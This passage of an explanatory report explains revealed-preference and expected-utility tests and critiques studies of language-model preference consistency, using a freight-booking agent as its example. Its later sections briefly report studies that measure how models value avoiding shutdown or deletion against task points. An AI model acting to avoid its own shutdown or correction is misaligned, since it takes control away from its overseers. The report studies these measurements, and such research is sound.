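Economists have used a similar test for much longer on consumers' choices about how to divide a budget among goods. Each of these choices reveals more than a choice between two options, because the consumer picks one bundle over every other bundle they could have afforded.

Suppose the freight agent buys cargo space each week. In the first week, air space costs $2 a unit and rail space $1, and the agent buys 4 units of air and 2 of rail. In the second week the prices are swapped, and it buys 2 units of air and 4 of rail. It spends $10 each week.

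| | Prices (air, rail) | Bundle bought (air, rail) | Cost of that bundle | Cost of the other week's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | $10 | $8 |
| Week 2 | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | $10 | $8 |

Each week, the agent could have bought the other week's bundle and spent the remaining $2 on more space. If it prefers more space to less, its first purchase shows that it strictly prefers the first bundle to the second, and its second purchase shows the reverse.

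Let x_t be the bundle that the agent buys at prices p_t, and let p_t · x_s be the cost of bundle x_s at those prices. The first bundle is directly revealed preferred to the second if p_1 · x_2 ≤ p_1 · x_1, and strictly so if the second was cheaper. Bundles can also be linked indirectly, through a chain of such comparisons. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, says:

> If x_t ranks at least as high as x_s, through one comparison or a chain of them, then the agent did not buy x_s when x_t was cheaper.

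The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this condition is exact. The following three statements are equivalent:

1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers u_t and λ_t, with every λ_t above 0, such that u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t · (p_t · x_s − p_t · x_t) for all s and t.
3. A continuous, increasing and concave utility function rationalizes the purchases.

Here u_t is the utility of the bundle in week t, and λ_t is roughly how much utility another dollar would have added that week. Concave means that additional amounts are worth no more than earlier ones. As *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) notes, a tester can check GARP directly or check whether an equivalent linear program has a solution. For the two weeks above, the inequalities are u_2 − u_1 ≤ −2λ_1 and u_1 − u_2 ≤ −2λ_2. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_1 + λ_2), which is impossible.

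If the numbers u_t and λ_t exist, they define a utility function. The utility of any bundle x is the smallest value of u_t + λ_t · (p_t · x − p_t · x_t) across all weeks t. Any bundle that was affordable in week t therefore has utility at most u_t, the utility of the bundle the agent bought that week.

Afriat's theorem also implies that no finite list of purchases can show that an agent's utility function has jumps or increasing returns. If the purchases fit any utility function for which every bundle has a better one arbitrarily close to it, they also fit one that is continuous and concave.

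GARP by itself doesn't test independence, because a bundle of cargo space is not a lottery. The tester can introduce known probabilities by selling tickets. Suppose each A ticket pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads and each B ticket pays $10 if it lands tails. A tickets cost $2 and B tickets cost $1, and the agent spends $10 on 4 A tickets and 2 B tickets. A single purchase can't violate GARP, but no agent that maximizes expected utility and prefers more money to less would make this one. The agent could have bought the same lottery, an even chance of $40 or $20, for $8 by choosing 2 A tickets and 4 B tickets.

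### Beliefs and preferences together

If an agent has to estimate the probabilities itself, its estimates can be inconsistent too. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of stated probabilities fits some probability distribution if and only if no Dutch book exists against it.

Suppose the freight agent assigns a 30% chance to a port strike and a 60% chance to no strike, and will trade bets at those odds. A bettor pays the agent 15 cents for a ticket worth 50 cents if there is a strike, and 30 cents for a ticket worth 50 cents if there isn't. The bettor has paid 45 cents and will receive 50 cents whatever happens. Andrews measures incoherence by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee when the stakes add up to at most $1, which a linear program can find and which is 5 cents here.

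Real forecasts involve many overlapping events, such as a strike at one port, at either of two ports, or at both. Andrews reports that Paleka and colleagues tested language models on logically related forecasts in 2025 and found substantial violations of consistency, even in models with extended reasoning. The consistency scores also predicted the forecasts' accuracy.

An agent can pass both de Finetti's test and Afriat's and still fail to act consistently on its beliefs. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a joint test in 2015. The agent divides a budget among claims, each of which pays $1 in one state of the world and nothing in the others. It passes if one probability distribution and one concave utility function of money explain all its purchases.

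For example, suppose the agent makes these two purchases:

| | Price of a strike claim | Price of a no-strike claim | Strike claims bought | No-strike claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase 1 | $0.60 | $0.30 | 8 | 4 |
| Purchase 2 | $0.50 | $0.50 | 6 | 5 |

The agent could have afforded the second bundle when it bought the first, but when it bought the second for $5.50, the first would have cost $6. The purchases therefore satisfy GARP, and some utility function over bundles fits them. Subjective expected utility, in which the agent weights each payoff's utility by its own probability for that state, does not fit, because the agent held more strike claims and fewer no-strike claims when strike claims were relatively expensive. Its probability of a strike could explain why it held many strike claims in both purchases, but not why it held more of them when their relative price was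 higher.

Echenique and Saito's condition has a long name, the Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility. It works as follows:

1. List pairs of payoffs from the record, with the larger payoff first in each pair.
2. Make sure that every state appears as often in first place as in second, and that every purchase does too.
3. For each pair, divide the price of the first claim by the price of the second, and multiply the results.

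The product must not exceed 1. In the example, the pairs are 8 and 6 for a strike, and 5 and 4 for no strike. The product is (0.60 ÷ 0.50) × (0.50 ÷ 0.30) = 2, so the record fails.

This is because an agent buys claims until each claim's price is proportional to its state's probability times the value of another dollar in that state. Balancing the list cancels the probabilities and any differences in the agent's budget. Only the values of another dollar remain, and these are never higher at the larger payoff when utility is concave.

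A tester can check the condition with a linear program instead of going through the lists one by one. But an agent may fail because it enjoys risk, which concavity excludes, because it needs money more in a strike than at other times, or because it is ambiguity-averse. Echenique and Saito have a version of the test for the second case, and Matthew Polisson, John Quah and Ludovic Renou developed finite-data tests that can cover the others. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) applied tests of this kind to people's portfolio choices. Andrews found no published test of subjective expected utility on choices by language models.

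Andrews lists the restriction to money as a limit of the joint test, which matters for freight because a late shipment is not a sum of money. A tester could attach a compensation payment to each outcome, but the test would then show how the agent handles compensation, not how it ranks lateness and loss. When the offers' probabilities are stated, the linear program for lotteries avoids this problem because it allows any kind of outcome.

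### How far a record is from consistent

These tests give yes-or-no answers, and long records nearly always contain some violation, so economists also measure how large the violations are. The usual measure for budgets is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, which Wen used to score agents with different roles. The tester shrinks every budget by the same factor e, so that the purchased bundle counts as preferred to another only if the other cost at most e times what the agent spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the contradictions disappear.

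In each of the two weeks of buying cargo space, the other week's bundle would have cost 80% of what the agent spent, so the index is 0.8. *Ever since Ellsberg* describes how to extend the index to expected utility. For the single purchase of coin-toss tickets, the extended index is also 0.8, although the ordinary one is 1.

The index can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose the agent buys (2, 2) at prices (1, 1), where (3, 1) would also have cost $4. At prices (2, 1), it buys (3, 1) for $7, though (2, 2) would have cost $6. These choices violate GARP. But any reduction of the first budget, however small, makes (3, 1) unaffordable and removes the contradiction, so the index is 1.

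Andrews proves that a tester can avoid such ties by drawing prices at random from a continuous range. The proof assumes that the price draws are independent, that income is fixed or drawn independently of prices, and that the agent spends its whole budget and bases each purchase only on the prices and income in that question. Under these conditions, with probability 1, the index equals 1 exactly when GARP holds. This is because, once one bundle is fixed, there is zero probability of drawing prices in another question that make it cost exactly that question's budget. The result doesn't cover prices rounded to whole dollars or an agent whose purchases depend on earlier questions.

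For subjective expected utility, Andrews proposes a similar measure, E. It multiplies the larger payoff in each pair by a factor e and ignores the pair if that payoff is no longer larger. In the strike example, the contradiction depends on comparing 5 with 4. That comparison is ignored once e falls to 0.8, so E is 0.8. Unlike Afriat's index, E equals 1 only when the record passes. Andrews also suggests using such measures as penalties in training.

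Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues against the common reading of a low index as waste, in which 0.8 means that the agent wasted 20% of its money. Waste implies a goal that the agent could have achieved for less money, but no utility function fits the agent's choices. The index also doesn't measure what the agent would have saved by buying the same bundles with the prices swapped. In one of Echenique's examples the index is 0.8, but buying each bundle at the other's prices would have saved 35%, not 20%.

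Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the index by stating more carefully what it means. If the index is 0.9, then for every well-behaved utility function, there is at least one purchase where the agent could have achieved the same utility for about 10% less. For some such function, no purchase allows a noticeably larger saving. This meaning is clear, but it describes the agent's worst purchase rather than its total overspending.

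Echenique's other objection is more serious for anyone who wants to rank agents. Two consumers, Alice and Bob, each switch between the same two sets of tastes. Alice uses one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Both have an index of 0.8, although Alice is much steadier. A measure that Houtman and Maks proposed in 1985 separates them by counting the fewest choices a tester must discard to make the rest consistent. The tester must discard one of Alice's purchases and five of Bob's.

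The money-pump index, which Echenique proposed with Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum, measures how much a trader could extract from the agent. In the cargo example, a trader could buy each bundle for $8 in the week the agent bought the other one, and sell it to the agent for $10 the following week. That is a profit of $4 on sales of $20, or 20%. The index is positive exactly when GARP fails, even when there are ties. But Andrews points out that it can jump when the agent's purchases change only slightly.

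Counting discarded choices also works for lotteries, where there may be no prices to shrink. But it treats every violation as equally bad, and finding the smallest number of choices to discard is computationally hard for long records. Echenique recommends reporting several measures together. That seems right for a standard too, since a company would respond differently to one serious violation than to many minor ones.

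### Results from language models

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first well-known budget test of a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. In each task the model divided 100 points between two goods at randomly generated prices. There were four pairs of goods: two risky assets; money now and money in a month; money for the model and money for someone else; and meat and tomatoes. Each record contained 25 tasks, and the model produced 100 records for each pair. The team also gave the tasks to 347 people from a representative US sample.

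With the usual price format, between 81 and 95 of the 100 records in each domain satisfied GARP exactly. The team then varied how it presented the tasks, in one case stating prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", and in another asking the model to choose from 11 possible divisions. The table gives the average efficiency indices.

| Domain | People, usual format | GPT, usual format | GPT, prices reversed | GPT, 11 options |
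|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The scores in the usual format support Andrews's account of this experiment, not Wen's. The new formats made both GPT and people less consistent, but the drop was larger for GPT.

The near-perfect scores are weaker evidence of preferences than they look. Suppose one point buys 0.4 units of A or 0.6 units of B, and an agent copies the ratio of those numbers, putting 40 points on A and 60 on B. It gets 16 units of A and 36 of B, which is the division that maximizes √A + √B. The same rule maximizes this function at all prices, so an agent that always followed it would get a perfect score. The function weights the two goods equally and has an exponent of 0.5. Chen and colleagues' estimates for GPT are close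 to this in every domain, with weights between 0.50 and 0.51 and exponents between 0.47 and 0.52. It would be a strange coincidence if the model valued tomatoes relative to meat just as it valued money later relative to money now.

The estimates don't prove that GPT used the rule. If it had, reversing the price format would have led it to buy equal amounts at any prices, and its response to prices did almost vanish in the risk and time tasks. But buying equal amounts also satisfies the axioms, so the rule can't explain why the scores fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model fell back on equal splits, which are common in text, when a format was unfamiliar. Whatever the cause, a tester should vary the format as well as the prices. Andrews would also put the same formal problem to a model in several wordings and count disagreements between its answers as violations.

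*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) adapted the method to moral questions. In October 2024, 39 models rated five statements from 0 to 5, including one on whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. After one unrestricted round, each model picked one of 100 possible sets of ratings in each of up to 160 rounds. A budget-like formula limited the sets, so that agreeing more with one statement meant compromising on another.

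The efficiency indices were low, and none exceeded 0.417. Seror attributes this partly to the design, because the 100 options were sampled at random and may have left out the answers a consistent model would have given. Seror therefore compared each model with 1,000 simulated records of random picks from the same options. Seven models scored higher than at least 95% of the simulated records, and two of these scored higher than at least 99%. Seror concludes that the seven models behaved as if guided by nearly stable moral preferences.

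This conclusion is stronger than the data allow. If all 39 models had answered at random, about two would have passed at the 5% level by luck. Seven did, but they oddly include Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and exclude GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. Five other models scored so low that at least 95% of the simulated records did as well or better. Doing better than random choice is also a much weaker standard than conforming to the axioms, and all seven passing records violate GARP.

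Tests on menus are closer to what a freight agent does. PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation for a software package, describes a test of GPT-4o-mini on five kinds of office decision, such as routing a support ticket or screening a job applicant. Each case had five possible actions, and the model chose from all ten pairs of them and from five menus of three. A record passed if one strict ranking of the actions explained all 15 choices. At temperature 0, between 74% and 92% of the records passed, depending on the kind of decision.

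In one failure, the model chose to give a job applicant a phone interview over putting the application on hold, but chose the hold when PrefGraph added the option of rejecting the applicant. PrefGraph interprets this as a drift toward the middle of the menu. It also found cases in which the model refused every mild response to severe online content. The test counted these refusals as violations, but PrefGraph considers them better read as a fixed limit on what the model will do.

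These models are all old now, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Published results of this kind for models released in 2026 are hard to find.

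## Getting preferences from an agent that does not store them

The linear program and the budget tests need a record of choices. The freight agent comes with no such record and stores no list of preferences, so the tester has to ask it questions or give it work. The form of the questions affects the answers, so an agent can be consistent within every format and still contradict itself across formats.

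Testers have used six kinds of data:

| Source of data | What it assumes | Which agents allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise questions | The agent reads both options correctly and picks by their content, not their position | Any agent that can pick one of two options |
| Prices | Money can measure every outcome, and a dollar means the same in each answer | Agents that can state a number |
| Budgets to divide | The goods are divisible, and the agent wants more of each | Agents that can handle quantities and prices |
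| Actions in a simulated task | The agent treats the simulation as it would treat real work | Agents that act, including those that do not use language |
| Output probabilities | A more probable answer reflects a stronger preference | Language models that expose their scores or that a tester can query many times |
| Internal activations | A pattern that predicts choices also represents preferences | Models whose weights the tester has |

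Pairwise questions are closest to the axioms, which compare two lotteries at a time. They also suit outcomes that have no price. For example, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses them to compare violations of seven moral principles. But they are slow. Ranking 66 lotteries over the outcomes "on time", "late" and "lost" can take 2,145 pairwise questions, compared with 66 questions for an agent that states prices.

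However, prices are numbers, and ranking options by number cannot produce a cycle, so a list of prices will look transitive no matter which agent produced it. A tester who uses prices needs to check them against preferences elicited in another format.

A simulated task comes closest to the agent's real job, but a wrong belief about the task can look like an odd preference. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, presented at ICLR 2026, addresses this by asking language models for probabilities in medical diagnosis problems and comparing them with what the models then do. It gives conditions under which the stated probabilities cannot be the beliefs of any rational agent. The freight agent could fail such a check if it rerouted a load when it reported a 10% chance of a port strike, but not when it reported a 30% chance, with the same costs both times. If rerouting helps only in a strike, no utilities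 explain both actions.

### Reading a model's scores for its answers

A language model chooses its next token, which is a word or part of a word, by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. The probability of token i is

> P(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ exp(u_j / τ),

where u_i is the token's score, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature. If the model has to answer "A" or "B", a tester with access to the scores can read them instead of repeating the question.

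Buchanan and Foster, in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, interpret these scores as utilities. The formula gives the same probabilities as a standard economic model in which a random amount is added to each option's utility and the agent picks the option with the highest total. Economists have to estimate the utilities from people's choices, whereas here a tester can observe them. But the equivalence holds for any model that picks tokens this way, however erratic, so it is not evidence of stable preferences. The scores within a single question cannot form a cycle, because numbers can always be ranked, so the evidence has to come from comparing scores across questions.

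Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models choices between investment portfolios, with no time to think before answering. Each portfolio had an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation, a measure of risk, between 10% and 55%. Seven of the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and inspect them, so the scores were available. For the other five, which included GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, the team mostly estimated the probabilities by asking each question 20 to 50 times. They then calculated six diagnostics, each running from 0 to 1:

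| Diagnostic | What it measures | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Probability that the model answers with one of the offered labels | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Equal treatment of two labels for the same portfolio | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Preference for a higher return with less risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Agreement of a third comparison with a chain of two | 0.857 | 1.000 |
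| Continuity | A point of indifference on the way from a worse portfolio to a better one | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Unchanged odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse one joins them | 0.122 | 0.920 |

The paper's text gives the lowest transitivity score as 0.957, but its table lists 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which means about one chain in seven ended in a cycle. The other eleven models scored above 0.95.

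These are good results on three of the diagnostics, but despite their names, the diagnostics directly test only one of the four vNM axioms, transitivity. "Completeness" here means answering within the menu, so an agent with a preferential gap between two portfolios would score 1 as long as it replied "A" or "B". The continuity diagnostic changes a portfolio's return and risk in steps, whereas the axiom concerns the probabilities in a mixture. A model that jumped from strongly preferring one portfolio to strongly preferring the other would pass the diagnostic. Independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns longer menus and is a different condition from the independence axiom. A return and a standard deviation also do not define a lottery, because many lists of outcomes and probabilities have the same return and standard deviation.

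The low reflexivity scores show that position strongly affects the models' choices. When both labels described the same portfolio, several models nearly always chose the same label. This bias is harmless by itself, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way. To keep position from distorting the other diagnostics, Buchanan and Foster asked each question twice, swapping the labels the second time, and took half the difference between the two score gaps.

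Suppose the freight agent's scores favour the first offer by 3 when air comes first, and by 1 when rail comes first. The corrected gap is (3 − 1)/2 = 1 in favour of air, which is a sensible estimate of how much the content of the offers matters. But at a low temperature the agent books whichever offer comes first, and the corrected figure does not show this.

Among the seven open-weight models, position alone decided none of the 1,260 comparisons in which one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It decided 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and 42% of those between portfolios of about equal estimated utility. Asking four of the models to explain their reasoning before choosing increased the position effect in all four and reversed its direction in one.

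### Risk attitudes that depend on the wording

Buchanan and Foster summarized each model's attitude to risk in a single number, β, by fitting the formula

> V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

to its choices, where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation. A model with a positive β is risk-averse, and all twelve were, with values from about 0.003 to 0.011.

A difference of that size can change a decision. Suppose a model must choose between a portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and a riskier one with 14% and 40%. The riskier portfolio scores higher under the formula when β is below about 0.005, so Qwen 3 8B, at 0.0031, should choose it, while Ministral 3 8B, at 0.0114, should choose the safer one.

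When the team presented the same portfolios to Ministral as a compact list instead of in full sentences, its β fell to 0.0043. The fitted formula now predicts that it will choose the riskier portfolio. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same change lowered β from 0.0091 to 0.0002. Ministral's transitivity score fell from 0.994 with the original wording to 0.893 with the list, while Llama's rose from 0.994 to 1.000. A tester who used only the original wording would have found almost no cycles in either model and would not have known that another wording would reverse some of their choices.

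The vNM axioms allow any of these risk attitudes, but a company may want a particular one. Buchanan and Foster showed that a developer can install it by fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model's weights. They trained Llama 3.1 8B until the gap between its scores matched the gap in V for a chosen β. When the target β was 0.0045, the estimate from the model's choices on new menus was 0.00456. When the target was 0.0001, which is close to ignoring risk, the estimate was 0.000087. Buchanan and Foster report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but their standard errors, 0.000017 and 0.000003, put the targets outside. Such small misses would rarely matter in practice.

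The training also penalized position effects, menu effects and cycles. Reflexivity rose from 0.836 to about 0.99 in both versions. But the more risk-averse version did worse than the original model on transitivity (0.958 versus 0.994) and on independence of irrelevant alternatives (0.800 versus 0.920), so training the model to have a preference did not make it more consistent in every respect.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

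Suppose a carrier offers the freight company a choice between a 90% chance of a $100 rebate and a 10% chance of a $900 rebate. Each is worth $90 on average. The agent chooses the likelier rebate. In separate sessions, the tester asks the agent for the lowest price at which it would sell each one. The agent answers $80 for the likelier rebate and $120 for the larger one.

Neither format reveals a problem by itself, but the answers conflict if both express the same preferences. The agent prefers the likelier rebate to the larger one, but considers the larger one as good as $120 and the likelier one as good as $80, so its preferences form a cycle. If the agent will also buy at the prices it quotes, a broker can swap its larger rebate for the likelier one, buy that for $80, and sell the larger one back for $120. The agent ends up with its original rebate and $40 less.

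The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern, now known as preference reversal, in people in 1971. A preregistered experiment in 2026 tested for it in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of gambles, each pairing a likely small prize with an unlikely large one, and collected every choice and every price in a separate session.

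Because the sessions were separate, no choice came with its own pair of prices. The only measure available was how often a randomly drawn choice would disagree with a randomly drawn pair of prices. Suppose a model chooses the likelier gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 40% of the time. Random pairs disagree in 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of cases. Some of that disagreement could be chance, but however the answers were paired, at least 80% − 40% = 40% of the pairs would disagree.

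On this measure, choices and prices disagreed 48.4% of the time at the models' lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at their highest. However the choices and prices were paired, they would have disagreed at least 34.2% and 27.1% of the time, respectively, so the pairing does not explain most of the disagreement. Most of the disagreement also ran in the direction that Lichtenstein and Slovic found. At the lowest settings, models chose the gamble more likely to win but priced the other higher in 38.9% of cases, and did the opposite in 9.5%. They rarely contradicted themselves when one gamble was plainly better, which suggests that they could read the gambles correctly. The write-up is unfinished, and the experiment does not establish a cause. One explanation from research on people is that asking for a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while asking for a choice draws attention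 to the chance of winning.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave a model a description of what a person wanted in a flight, apartment or hotel, and compared its answers to two kinds of price question on that person's behalf. One asked for the most the person would pay for a single item. The other asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as good as another.

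Suppose the freight agent would pay up to $900 for an air booking and $700 for a rail booking. It should then pay up to $200 extra to have air instead of rail. If it says $120, the two kinds of question disagree by $80. The extra amounts should also add up:

> extra for air over sea = extra for air over rail + extra for rail over sea.

Requiring the amounts to add up is a stronger condition than transitivity. If the agent would pay $120 extra for air over rail, $100 for rail over sea and $300 for air over sea, its ranking is consistent but its amounts are not, because the first two sum to $220.

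Ford and colleagues asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 300 questions each, and repeated every question 15 times. They sorted the questions into nine groups and tested whether any single set of dollar values could explain a model's average answers in each group. For five of the models, no such set existed for any group. For Qwen 3.6 27B, no such set existed for four of the nine groups.

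Most of the inconsistency was between the two kinds of question. Depending on the model, the two kinds gave detectably different values in 42% to 88% of comparisons and favoured opposite offers in 2% to 12.5%. The amounts failed to add up in 6% to 69% of the chains tested. For hotels, even the best-fitting values left a typical error of 19% to 45% of the listed price.

Ford and colleagues assume that the value of an offer is the value of the item minus its price. The vNM axioms do not require this, since each extra dollar may matter more to someone who has already spent a lot. Small deviations from this formula are therefore weak grounds for failing an agent. The opposite rankings are harder to excuse, because a company that used the agent both to bid for cargo space and to choose between offers would get different bookings depending on which task it gave the agent.

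Instead of asking an agent how much it would pay, a tester can vary a price and record whether the agent accepts it. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) does this with repeated votes on a tax for watersheds. In one version of the question, Claude Sonnet 5's votes implied that a household with an income of $75,000 would pay $1,155 a year, compared with an average of $316 for people. Claude Haiku 4.5's votes did not vary reliably with the size of the tax in any of the nine versions, so no price could be inferred from them.

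### Fitting a utility function

A tester can also look for utilities that predict most of an agent's answers, instead of checking the answers against one another. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 23 language models and 500 outcomes described in text, such as receiving a ceramic coffee mug, receiving $5,000 or stopping an attempt to shut the model down. It asked the models about each selected pair of outcomes 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often they chose each outcome.

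They then fitted a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), as if its utility varied a little every time the agent considered it. The predicted chance of choosing x over y is

> P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0.2 and both have a spread of 0.5, the predicted chance is 87%. The fitting procedure adjusts the averages and spreads until the predictions come as close as possible to the recorded frequencies.

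Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on pairs not used for fitting. The utilities predicted GPT-4o's preferred outcome in 92.0% of these pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated agent that answered at random. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Cycles were rarer in larger models, and occurred in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest ones. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

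*Utility Engineering* has weaker evidence on completeness. It treats a model's growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an agent can be indifferent between outcomes and still have complete preferences. The February 2025 version describes a preferential gap as a missing link between two outcomes, but forcing the model to choose hides such gaps.

To test expected utility, they added lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and uncertain events, such as a coming election, where the model had to judge the probabilities itself. They compared each lottery's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The difference was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.87.

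The difference did not reach zero, so this is evidence of a trend but not of conformance. It also relies on an assumption the axioms do not make, that how often an agent picks an outcome measures how much better the outcome is. If a freight agent always picks on time over late, and late over lost, its choices reveal only the order of the three outcomes. The fit must still give "late" a value between the other two, and a wrong value could make an agent that satisfies independence appear to violate it.

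Mazeika and colleagues also examined the internal states of three Llama models. They trained linear probes to predict the fitted utility of an outcome from the model's internal state as it processed the outcome's description. A linear probe multiplies each number in that state by a weight and adds up the results. The probes did little better than chance for the 1-billion-parameter model, but for the 70-billion-parameter model they predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

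This suggests that large models represent something like the value of an outcome. It does not show that they use this representation to choose. The probes also cannot independently confirm the fit, because their training data came from the same choices. A probe could still help a tester find pairs of outcomes with nearly equal utilities, which would be good candidates for further questions.

### Changing one option a little at a time

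Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar argue in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) that it is too easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of answers. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and varied a single feature of each to make a ladder of seven versions, ordered from least to most desirable. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, they kept 100 ladders.

A freight version would compare one air booking with a series of rail bookings whose chance of arriving on time rises from 35% to 65% in steps of five points. If the agent prefers each rail booking to the next less reliable one, raising rail's chance of arriving on time should never make the agent less likely to choose rail. If it prefers rail at 50% to air, and air to rail at 55%, its preferences are cyclic, because it also prefers rail at 55% to rail at 50%.

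The researchers compared every step of every ladder with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. That gave 3,000 curves for each model, and a curve passed if the model's rate of choosing the ladder outcome never fell from one step to the next. Only 59.5% of the curves passed on average across 16 combinations of models and settings. Yet when the models compared the steps of a ladder directly, they put them in the intended order 97.3% of the time, so the failed curves mostly contradicted the models' own rankings.

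The results would have looked much better if judged by a fitted model. Ajayi and colleagues fitted one that used the step and the comparison statement to predict choices in questions it had not seen. Given a random pair of answers, one in which the tested model chose the ladder outcome and one in which it did not, the fitted model assigned the ladder outcome a higher probability in the first 91.8% of the time. Shuffling the steps lowered this to 66.4%, which confirms that the steps mattered. For GLM-4.5 Base, the figure was 79.4%, although only 10.1% of its curves passed.

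Larger models were not always more consistent. The table gives the percentage of curves that passed for the models tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

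Ajayi and colleagues emphasize that reasoning improved consistency at every size of GPT-5.4. But it made only a small difference to Opus and Nemotron, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid did worse with it.

The pass rates also don't rank the models fairly. A flat curve passes, so a model passes on any curve where it always prefers the ladder outcome to an unrelated statement, however much the outcome changes. Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest pass rate but also the fewest curves with a reliable upward trend, 58%. Some of its success may come from comparisons too lopsided to reveal a contradiction. Conversely, a model that is indifferent and picks at random will almost always fail, since seven random rates are unlikely to be in order. Ajayi and colleagues report that most choices were decisive, so randomness is unlikely to explain all the failures.

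In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) used a simulated game to test how a model trades points against threatened harms such as shutdown and deletion. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. Its stated goal is to maximize points, but picking 3 also brings the threatened harm, at an intensity from 0 to 10. In a version with a reward, picking 2 earns the model free time. The researchers repeated each question 50 times at every intensity and estimated the intensity at which the model would pick 3 half the time.

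The intensity had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and category. The abstract reports meaningful coherence in only five combinations (10.4%), while the introduction gives 8.3%, which would be four. The researchers conclude that current systems lack unified preference structures.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. A model that always picks 3 is following its instructions, and its choices fit a utility function that ranks points above everything else. Likewise, if a model never picks 3 in the deletion category, its choices there fit a utility function that ranks avoiding deletion first. A lack of trade-offs would be inconsistent only if the model made trade-offs between the same outcomes elsewhere. Ajayi and colleagues have the stronger objection to Mazeika and colleagues, because the failures they report are contradictions between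 a model's own answers.

### Why a good fit is weaker than an exact pass

Suppose an agent ranks 500 outcomes from best to worst and follows the ranking in every pair except one. When offered the best and worst outcomes, it pays a fee to get the worst. The ranking still predicts more than 99.999% of its choices across the 124,750 pairs. The exception creates a cycle with each of the other 498 outcomes, but a tester who sampled 10,000 of the more than 20 million triples would probably find no cycle. The linear program from the exact test would reject the complete record, and its certificate would include that pair.

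A fit can also miss contradictions because the tester never asks for the comparisons that would expose them. By default, Mazeika and colleagues' method samples about 9,000 of the 124,750 pairs. The pairs held back for testing are of the same kind, so they may miss the same contradictions. Ajayi and colleagues found contradictions by adding outcomes slightly different from those on the original list.

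The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A model can have a broad ranking that predicts most of its choices and still reverse itself on small changes. A fit that is right 92% of the time is useful to a researcher who wants to know roughly what a model values, but a tester deciding whether an agent meets a requirement needs to investigate the other 8%. Some of those errors may come from near-ties or random slips. Because a single slip can fail an exact test, a failed record needs statistical analysis before the tester draws a conclusion about the agent.

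### Asking each question in several ways

No single format is good enough, so the standard should list several versions of each question in advance. For the freight agent, a tester could use both orders of the offers, three wordings, and two formats, a direct choice and a pair of prices. That makes twelve versions of every pair, or six if the agent does not handle prices. A requirement can then cover them together:

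> R5. If the agent pays a fee to get p instead of q in one listed version of a question, it does not pay a fee to get q instead of p in another.

The fee rules out ties, as in the earlier requirements. With prices, the tester can require the quoted values to differ by more than the fee.

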